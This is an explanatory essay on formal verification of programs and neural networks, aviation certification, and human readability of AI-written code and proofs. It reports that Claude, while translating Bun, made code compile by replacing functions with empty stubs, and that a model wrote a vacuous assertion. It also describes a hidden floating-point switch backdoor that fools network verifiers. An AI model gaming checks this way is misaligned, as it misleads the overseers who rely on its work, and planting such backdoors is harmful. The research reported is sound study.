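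Researchers have proved some of these properties. IronFleet's developers proved that their system keeps making progress and that its messages always fit the network's size limit. Verdi's and Chapar's proofs did not cover progress, which helps explain why so many of their bugs made servers hang. *SECOMP* (2024) cites a 2013 proof by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues that the seL4 kernel enforces limits on the flow of information between programs. The proof covers information passed through memory and other stored data, but not information an attacker can infer from timing.

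*Granite* (2026) extends proof to information leaks from the processor itself. It defines a contract for part of the RISC-V instruction set that specifies what each instruction does and what information it may leak. It then proves that a processor design satisfies the contract, even when the processor predicts which way a branch will go and executes instructions before the outcome is known.

Each property added to a proof adds something to the trusted base. The KVX version of CompCert contains tables of how many steps each instruction takes. If an entry is wrong, the compiled program runs more slowly but still gives the right answers. In a tool that calculates worst-case execution time, the same mistake could make the bound false. *Granite*'s proof removes the processor design from the trusted base, which still includes the contract of about 700 lines, the models of memory and the outside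 world, the definition of what an attacker can observe, Rocq's kernel, and the program that prints the design for manufacture.

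## Assessing a neural network

Programs and processors follow rules that people wrote, while a neural network computes with *weights*, the numbers produced by training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe machine-learned functions as inferred from data instead of coded from requirements. This makes reading a network and proving it correct weaker grounds for trust than they are for a program or processor.

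Tracing still works on the program that runs the network, but it reveals very little. The program is short. For each neuron in a layer, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the products, and usually replaces a negative total with 0:

```
for each neuron j:
    total = constant[j]
    for each input i:
        total = total + weight[j][i] * input[i]
    output[j] = max(0, total)
```

Every instruction in the object code can be traced to a line of source code, and a handful of tests can meet even the coverage rules for Level A. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the network useless without affecting the tracing or the coverage. The network's behavior depends on its weights, but no requirement accounts for any particular weight.

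Proving a neural network correct requires a specification, but people often train a network because nobody can write one for the task, as with recognizing pedestrians. They can still usually state narrower requirements exactly, and for some networks it is worth proving that the network meets them.

### Proving a property of a network

A *property* of a network pairs a region of inputs with a set of acceptable outputs. It holds if every input in the region gives an output in the set. A proof has to cover the whole region, which tests can only sample.

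Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use an example with one input, two neurons and one output:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
output = a + b
```

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and the output must never exceed 1.5. A simple method, *interval bounds*, carries the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2.

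That upper bound is above 1.5, so the property remains unproved. The bound is too pessimistic because a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b reaches 1 only when x is −1. Splitting the region in two removes the problem:

| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Range of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The output never exceeds 1 in either half, so the property holds for every permitted x.

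Splitting can quickly produce too many cases to check. Each neuron either passes its total on or outputs 0, so a network with 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Their method, Reluplex, looks for an input that violates the property. It lets some neurons' values be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs. It often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

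Even two neurons are easy to misread. Katz and colleagues write that this network's output is always identical to its input, but their equations give the absolute value of the input, so an input of −1 gives an output of 1. The error doesn't affect their example, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried its developers because certified avionics hardware has little memory. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

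Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It scores each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The recommended advisory is the one with the lowest score.

The developers did not want the network to match the old table exactly, because the network gives smooth answers between the table's entries and sometimes did better than the table. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten narrower properties instead of using the table as the specification. One requires a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

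Reluplex ran 171 checks, each of one property on one network. It proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a wrong advisory in an encounter they had not simulated.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that giving it the worst score turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The proofs failed because the expectation was mistaken, and people had to make that judgment.

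None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft avoid each other. Proving that they do would require a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory. The proofs do rule out specific kinds of bad advice for every input in a region, which simulation cannot do.

The tools have become much faster since 2017, when proving one property of a single network took about 50 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an extended set of 186 checks on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled every check, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

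### How far the tools reach

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It works on the same principle as the two-neuron example, but uses tighter bounds than simple intervals and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor.

The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty because the size of the input region also matters, and some of those properties allow only one pixel to vary.

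Most of the image problems concern *local robustness*, which means that the network's label for a particular test picture stays the same under any small change to the brightness of its pixels. Each pixel is typically allowed to change by one or two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. The proof does not show that the label is right, and it does not cover pictures outside that range. An assessor who sees "verified robust" should ask which pictures and how large a change the proof covers.

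Networks that must tolerate larger changes are less accurate. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. One such network sorts small color pictures into ten classes and is meant to tolerate changes of up to eight brightness levels. It labeled 57% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% of the test pictures were labeled correctly and would keep the same label under any such change.

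Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks uses two small transformers that classify pictures. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and label about 60% of pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to a change of one brightness level for 123 of 200 pictures.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result deserves suspicion because a faulty verifier could get the same score as an excellent one. The organizers can penalize a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed pictures with easily found counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

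Other tools also gave such answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and gave none. These tools are part of the trusted base, and most give the assessor only a verdict. The organizers' long-term goal is to require a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

One set of problems involves classifying sentences. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights uses them to assign the sentence to one of two classes, for example to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box containing their numbers. The network satisfies the property if it classifies every point in the box correctly. Two tools settled all 1,080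 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

Neither result is easy to interpret. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

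Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision. Calculated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. The order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order of operations can depend on the hardware and the software library, and on a parallel processor it can change from run to run.

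Szász and colleagues used this to hide malicious behavior in a network. A few neurons calculate a sum like the one above, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 on a particular kind of computer. The rest of the network uses the result as a switch, classifying inputs normally on most computers but swapping the classes on the targeted one. Every verifier they tested gave a wrong result for the targeted computer, because each had proved something about the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

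An honest supplier would not build such a switch, but rounding can invalidate proofs even without one. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness claims about a network somebody else had trained. Reluplex also calculated with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues regularly checked that the accumulated error stayed small, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results. Such a tool would have trouble meeting DO-333, which requires a method that never reports a property as true when it may be false.

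The competition's organizers now run each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. This makes the scoring reproducible but does not show how the network would behave on a different computer.

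Researchers are trying several ways to close the gap:

- *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard format for stating properties, makes users declare explicitly when a verifier may treat the network as a function on real numbers. The assumption remains, but an assessor can see it.
- *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system that uses one definition of the network in Lean for both running it and proving things about it. Developers usually convert a network between several formats, and each conversion can change its meaning.
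- *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes hardware that calculates with real numbers to whatever precision is needed.

Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, including how it rounds numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 neural network verification tasks. ESBMC, in its basic setting, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

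For now, an assessor can ask for a margin to cover rounding error. In the two-neuron example, a developer could prove a limit of 1.49 instead of 1.5, then show that rounding cannot add more than 0.01, whatever the order of the additions. This second step would also expose a hidden switch, because a sum involving 2⁵³ can have a large rounding error. In a big network, though, the worst-case error may be too large for the margin to be practical.

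### What aviation will accept in place of tracing

No developer can link each weight to a requirement, so in aviation the link to requirements has to come from the data and test results. EASA's approach, called *learning assurance*, requires developers to justify the process that produced the network as well as the result. They have to show that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, that the network also performs well on data it was not trained on, and that the software on the aircraft behaves like the network they tested.

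EASA also asks for explanations of the network's behavior. Developers and accident investigators need to know why it gave a particular output, and pilots need enough information to decide whether to follow that output. These explanations do not restore structural legibility, since they can describe an output without matching the network's parts to a design.

Formal methods can supply some of the evidence. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published a joint report on this in 2023. Collins also contributed three networks to the competition. They estimate how long a mechanical part will last, and each has between 60,000 and 262,000 weights. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges, which is closer to an engineering requirement than robustness to small changes in a picture. Seven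 tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

The most important new standard is still unfinished. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard would need to provide. The first gap that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) list in their slides from August 2025 is the current approach's dependence on "knowledge-based engineering", with its requirements and models. They expected to publish the standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, in June 2026.

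That date passed, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for December 31. Papers on its use in practice and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027. The title has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a "process standard for development and certification approval", while the current title uses the phrase "development and assurance considerations". The change may mean that the committee now expects the document to settle fewer questions, though a title is weak evidence of that.

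Apart from rounding, a neural network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so the working group's page is misleading when it describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The problem for assessors is that nobody can predict the output from the requirements.

*Can Machine Learning Models Be Verified Under Existing Aerospace Certification Standards?*, an unsigned article in Hardware AI Review, points out that developers can argue from how well their tests represent real conditions, but that current standards give authorities no way to evaluate such an argument. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report from June 2026, also finds uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. Until ED-324 is published and the authorities recognize it, developers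 will probably have to agree with them on the evidence for each project, as Airbus did when it first replaced unit tests with proofs.

### Understanding a network to shorten the proof

The competition's tools are far from being able to verify large language models. One possible approach is to use knowledge of how a network works to shorten the proof. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it uses, and to describe that algorithm in terms people can follow. This would supply some of the structural legibility that training does not provide.

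Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small transformers. Each had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Accuracy averaged 99.92% across the networks.

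Each network gives every input number a share of its attention and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others. For the input 50, 49, 20, 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets almost all the rest, so the network's answer is 50.

This knowledge makes much shorter proofs possible. If the network gives the right answer when the remaining places hold copies of any one smaller number, it also gives the right answer when they hold a mixture of those numbers, because the attention mechanism calculates a weighted average. The proof therefore needs to cover combinations of only three different numbers instead of four. Each number's weight in the average depends almost entirely on its size, so a still shorter proof can group many small numbers together and assume the worst case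 for them.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The weighted average | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof is an excellent tradeoff. It takes about four million times less work than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof reduces the work by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Without a careful way of combining separate estimates, its guarantee would fall to 34.9%.

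Nobody has to trust the explanation of the network, because Gross and colleagues proved that their calculation never overestimates the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weak but still true. Similarly, a bad hint to a translation validator cannot make it accept an incorrect translation.

Compact proofs can also test explanations of a network. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, those whose simplified description matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a measure of how accurate and simple an explanation is, and also cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

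The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An explanation leaves out small parts of the weights that seem to have no pattern, and the proof has to assume that their effects combine in the worst possible way. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In one attempt, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, in which case more research into the mechanism would not help. They suggest that researchers might have to accept estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees.

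This example is also much simpler than a language model. The networks have one layer and lack components that ordinary transformers have. The task has an exact specification, and a programmer could do it in one line of code. The guarantee is also only an average over all inputs, so an accuracy of at least 95.3% doesn't show which inputs fail. That might be enough for a spelling checker, but an assessor of ACAS Xu would want to know that no failure occurs when another aircraft is close.

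### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of sufficiently capable or dangerous AI systems to demonstrate their safety to at least the standard that critical infrastructure has to meet. Their proposal has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
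- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For example, an AI system might control the gates of a dam. The world model would describe how the water level responds to rain and to the gates. The specification could require the level to stay below 40 meters, except with some very small probability. The verifier would have to prove that the system's commands meet the specification.

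The world model is the weakest point. Fetzer's objection applies with more force here because the model has to describe much more than a computer. If the model leaves out landslides, a landslide could push water over the dam without contradicting the proof. Engineers have good models of dams and can measure whether the assumptions still hold. Nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot conversation will affect the user, so the approach suits narrow control systems much better than general assistants.

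Another difficulty is that "does no serious harm" is not an exact specification like "below 40 meters", and any exact substitute is likely to leave something out. Verification would also have to work for networks many times larger than those in the competition. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach could plausibly give useful guarantees while remaining competitive with AI systems that have none. The approach is easiest to justify where a failure would be catastrophic and the system's possible actions are few, because a provable system may then be worth the loss of flexibility.

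Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, describes an approach that avoids some of these problems in his later talk *Provably Safe AI*. He argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful networks directly, and should instead use them to help write ordinary programs with proofs. He reports that AI systems succeeded on 27% of such tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and that a project is under way to verify the messaging app Signal.

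This returns the problem to accepting AI-written code, where the assessor has a specification and a checker. It works for a messaging app, which programmers already know how to write, but helps much less with tasks such as recognizing pedestrians, because no one knows what program to ask for.

### Proving each answer instead of the model

When a proof about the whole network isn't feasible, an assessor can ask for a proof about each output. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls this *proof-carrying output*. An authority publishes an exact rule that relates inputs to acceptable outputs, and the AI system returns each answer with a proof that the answer obeys the rule. Translation validation similarly checks each compiled program instead of proving the compiler correct.

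Tax is one of the three case studies. In a simplified version, the tax is 20% of any income above 10,000. For an income of 35,000, an AI system answers 5,000 and supplies the steps: 35,000 − 10,000 = 25,000, and 20% of 25,000 is 5,000. A proof checker confirms the steps, regardless of how large the network is or whether anyone understands it. An ordinary program could calculate a tax this simple without the AI system. Proofs are more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as the best permitted combination of hundreds of deductions.

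Avni and colleagues also want a record that nobody can alter. Before acting on the answer, the user stores a cryptographic commitment in an append-only ledger. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the version of the checker and the time. It reveals none of these, but the user cannot give an auditor a different proof later. A proof alone would not assure the auditor of this, because somebody could have written it after the event.

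Avni and colleagues state that the method does not establish that the published rule is correct or that the inputs are genuine. If the taxpayer earned 35,000 but the document states 25,000, the system can still prove that the tax is 3,000. They also state that the method does not apply to free-form prose, which rules out much of what people use language models for. For example, a letter advising someone whether to accept a job offer contains hardly anything that a checker could confirm.

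Actions are harder to check than calculations because their results lie in the future. Another case study, on self-driving vehicles, uses a logic for statements about measurements over a limited time. A rule might require the distance to the car ahead to stay above 10 meters for the next five seconds. To prove this before the vehicle moves, the system has to make an assumption about the car ahead, such as how hard it can brake. This assumption is a small world model, and the proof is reliable only to the extent that the model is accurate.

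A system that checks its actions by proof also needs a fallback for when a proof fails or takes too long. Some decisions can wait for a person, but a car at highway speed must have a fallback ready, such as slowing down in its lane. Someone has to show that this fallback is safe in the situations where the car would use it.

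## Deciding what people must still be able to read

Suppose the software in a self-driving car proves each maneuver safe before making it, and the car still hits the one in front. If the proof checker worked, one of the proof's assumptions was false, perhaps the one about how hard the other car could brake. To find out which, investigators need the measurements the software used. Engineers then need something they can understand well enough to change, so that they can prevent another crash.

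People read software for several purposes, and a proof serves some of them much better than others.

| Purpose of reading | Does a proof serve it? | What people need as well |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Yes, for every property in the specification | A readable specification, and tests from an independent source |
| Finding functions nobody requested | In part | Source code that people can trace to requirements |
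| Repair and change | In part | The source, and a way to repeat the proof |
| Accident investigation | In part | Logs, a list of the proof's assumptions, and annotations that link the executable to its source |
| Assigning responsibility | No | A record of who approved the specification, the assumptions and the release |
| Learning from the artifact | Hardly | A proof with explanations, or a simpler version written for readers |

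The function that adds up the whole numbers below v became seven puzzling instructions when Clang compiled it. If the customer wants to add up only the even numbers, a programmer changes the C loop so that x goes up by two, updates the specification and compiles again. Nobody has to understand the seven instructions, because nobody edits them. Without the C source, the programmer would first have to work out the formula Clang used.

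If the computer returned 11 for the input 5, a proof about the object code would let an investigator rule out the program as the cause. The cause would have to be a false assumption, such as the assumption that the memory is reliable. But the investigator can reason this way only if somebody recorded the input and the output.

A proof rules out an unrequested function only if the specification covers what that function does. It also doesn't show who decided that v(v − 1)/2 was what the customer meant.

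Investigators can rely on readable source in place of an opaque executable only if a verified compiler or a translation validator has established that the two match. Otherwise, the program they study may behave differently from the one that ran.

### How much code people can read

AI can write code far faster than people can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines.

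Suppose a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour. One reading of a program as long as the original would take about 2,677 hours, and one reading of everything the change added would take 5,046. The rate is only an assumption, since it depends on the code and the reader, but even a much faster reader would need months:

| Lines read per hour | 535,496 lines | 1,009,272 lines |
|---|---|---|
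| 100 | 5,355 hours | 10,093 hours |
| 200 | 2,677 hours | 5,046 hours |
| 500 | 1,071 hours | 2,019 hours |
| 1,000 | 535 hours | 1,009 hours |

At 200 lines an hour, 58 people working eight hours a day could have read the whole change during those 11 days. One person working the same hours would have had to read more than three lines a second. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person six and a half hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

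Sumner, who created Bun, read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig code but did not try to read everything. The existing test suite made more than a million checks, and nobody removed or skipped any of its tests. Whenever one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences from the Zig code. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

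Reading samples works well for faults that recur. At one stage, Claude was supposed to make all the code compile, and it did so partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones. It also began writing long comments about its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

Samples are much less useful for finding isolated faults. The Zig code had 1,448 files. If a bad habit affects one translated file in ten, someone who reads 50 files at random has a better than 99% chance of opening an affected one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If a fault is in a single file, the chance of opening that file is 50/1,448, or about 3.5%, and the reader still has to notice the fault.

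Noticing can be difficult. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the translation and failed after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one pair of lines was:

```
Zig:     assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)
Rust:    debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The Zig line and the Rust line each add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always adds the file, but in the release version of a Rust program, the compiler leaves out the whole line, including the step that adds the file. This sometimes broke a feature that updates web pages while developers work on them. A person comparing the two programs part by part would find that these lines match perfectly.

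Nineteen is a small number for such a large program, but it counts only the faults that somebody later found, so the reviewers may have missed more. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The close match between the two versions did help with maintenance, because developers who knew the Zig code could understand the Rust code. In this project, readable structure helped more reliably with making changes than with finding faults.

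### Comments that a checker has proved

People also misjudge code short enough to read in full, as professional developers often did in the TiCoder study. Proof can help by giving readers statements about the code that they have less reason to doubt.

*Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a C program together with assertions about what should hold at particular lines. Checking tools try to prove each assertion, and the system adds the ones they prove to the program as comments in ordinary English. On 17 programming tasks, the model wrote 514 assertions, and the tools proved 474 of them (92%) without relying on any of the others.

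Wu and colleagues then put ten multiple-choice questions about the programs to online workers with a background in information technology. For each question, at least 20 people saw a program with the proved comments and at least 20 others saw it without them. The workers completed 400 tasks in total, though some may have done several.

People with the comments were more accurate on eight questions and equally accurate on the other two. One of the largest differences was on the question about the order in which a program prints the points of a network, where 100% of answers were correct with comments and 40% without. People with comments took longer on that question, 96 seconds compared with 82, but were faster overall.

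The questions favored the comments because Wu and colleagues based each question on one proved assertion, so a reader who found the right comment had most of the answer. The study is good evidence that people can find and use a proved statement within the three-minute limit. It doesn't show that the comments would help people find more faults, because none of the questions involved looking for them.

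A comment can also suggest more than the tools have proved. For a sorting program, the model was supposed to state that a counter equals the number of swaps. It wrote this assertion:

```
*total_swaps = local_total_swaps;
assert(*total_swaps == local_total_swaps);
```

The second line only repeats the first, so the assertion would still hold if the program had failed to count some swaps. The tools also check a version of each program in which no loop runs more than five times, so a comment may be false for longer inputs. Wu and colleagues warn that such partial specifications may lead people to trust the whole program.

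Even so, the method lets proof and reading support each other. Ordinary comments go unchecked and can become outdated as the program changes. An assessor could ask developers to print the exact assertion and its limits next to the English text, so readers could spot an empty assertion like the one about swaps.

### Whether a proof needs readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave readers a larger role because they held that people come to trust a proof by retelling and reusing it. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their remark that of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year, "[o]nly a tiny fraction come to be understood and believed" by many mathematicians.

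De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would do even worse. They objected that the proofs are unreadable, that programs constantly change, that many have very complicated specifications, and that programs lack continuity. A slightly thicker beam is about as strong as the old one, but changing `<` to `<=` can make a program useless, so a proof about one version may reveal little about the next. The 1977 version of their paper opened by quoting the logician J. Barkley Rosser as asking how someone who proposes an exact definition of a vague, intuitive idea can show that the two are the same.

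The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in 1979. A note about the reply, *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but rejects its conclusions about verification. According to the note, the paper offered a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a completely unrealistic kind of verification. The dispute has never quite ended. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recounts that when Harry Lewis of Harvard planned to include the paper in a book of classics, a colleague objected.

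Machine checking answers much of the 1979 argument. A proof checker examines every step, which people reading a long proof seldom manage. People also read the checker, try to break it and write competing versions, so the social process that De Millo and colleagues described now applies to the checker and benefits every proof it checks. AI has weakened the objection about change too, since an agent can often repair a proof after the code or the tools change.

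Rosser's question remains, because no checker can tell whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. In a large container, the density should exceed the ideal value by no more than an error term that shrinks as the container grows. The intended theorem uses one constant in that term for all packings. Although the project was careful, its formal theorem allowed a different constant for each packing, a difference that a reader pointed out in 2017.

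Kallel and El Louadi also compare two announcements by OpenAI. In May 2026, a model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and other mathematicians soon accepted the result. In August, OpenAI published ten results with complete Lean proofs. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about one of them, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups.

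In the August release, the proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, but the statements that people had to understand took up only 55.6 kilobytes, or 0.263% of the Lean code. The statement about Connes's conjecture was 223 lines long. The hard part is checking the 218 definitions that OpenAI's files introduced instead of using those in Lean's mathematical library. Somebody has to compare each one with its usual meaning, and for Connes's conjecture that takes a specialist who also reads Lean. OpenAI's records listed the work as "agent-reviewed".

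Kallel and El Louadi conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, demand grows for the few people who can judge what a statement means. Their measurements support this, but the dispute is a weaker example than they suggest. One critic objected that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes this property with its standard definition. This answers the objection, because a sound checker would have rejected the proof if the groups lacked the property. The argument continued partly because so few people could read 223 lines well enough to see this. Experts still need to judge the other definitions, including one that may cover fewer cases than mathematicians intend.

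### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, a machine-checked proof settled a famous question in computer science before anyone had a simple explanation of the answer. The question concerns 3-SAT, a larger relative of the puzzle with four demands on x and y. A 3-SAT problem has n yes-or-no quantities, and each demand joins three of them, or their opposites, with "or". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that any method needs time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed c above 0.

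On October 26, OpenAI announced that an AI system had refuted the hypothesis, and published a Lean proof. The exponent in the new method grows roughly like

n log log n / √(log n)

which falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Two days later, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, accepting weaker bounds for clarity. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Mazor and Pass had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore constructions, but the main ideas were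 their own.

This is evidence against the strong form of the 1979 argument, because Fortnow, an expert, was willing to believe the result before checking the proof. But the simpler proofs and a second refutation from Anthropic also gave him reasons for confidence, so it isn't a clean test. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

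Even a person can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed right. When Fortnow's advisor asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow had no answer. Fortnow understood it years later, when writing a different proof with Sophie Laplante.

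People who read OpenAI's paper on 3-SAT also learned things its theorem leaves out. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so the method is no better than brute force on any problem that fits in a computer. The theorem is still true because it describes what happens as the problem grows without limit. But an assessor who wanted a fast 3-SAT program and looked only at the theorem could have accepted a useless one.

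Some later work relied only on the fact that the hypothesis was false, not on why. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rebuild such arguments on a weaker hypothesis that remains plausible. Other work relied on the proof itself. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) uses the new algorithms to show that ordinary computers can imitate, in less than exponential time, certain theoretical machines that explore many possibilities at once. It also derives another result from a stronger consequence of the proof, which the theorem about 3-SAT does not state.

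Volunteer experts hurried to simplify this proof because it overturned a famous hypothesis. They are unlikely to do the same for most artifacts, such as a payroll program or most of the 712 papers that OpenAI released earlier that month. An organization that wants to learn from an artifact will usually have to pay somebody to write a readable version.

### Three decisions

The purposes of reading matter to different degrees for a cryptographic routine, a flight-control function and a business service that changes every week.

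| Purpose | Cryptographic routine | Flight-control function | Business service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Proof against a short formula | Proof of its contract, then tests with the other parts | Proof of a few lasting rules, with reading and tests for the rest |
| Finding unrequested functions | Proof that covers every output and change to memory | Human search of the source | Human review of each change |
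| Repair and change | Generate the routine again | Edit the source, then repeat the proof | Edit the code, often in a hurry |
| Accident investigation | Exact version and public test cases | Recorded inputs and outputs | Detailed logs of transactions |
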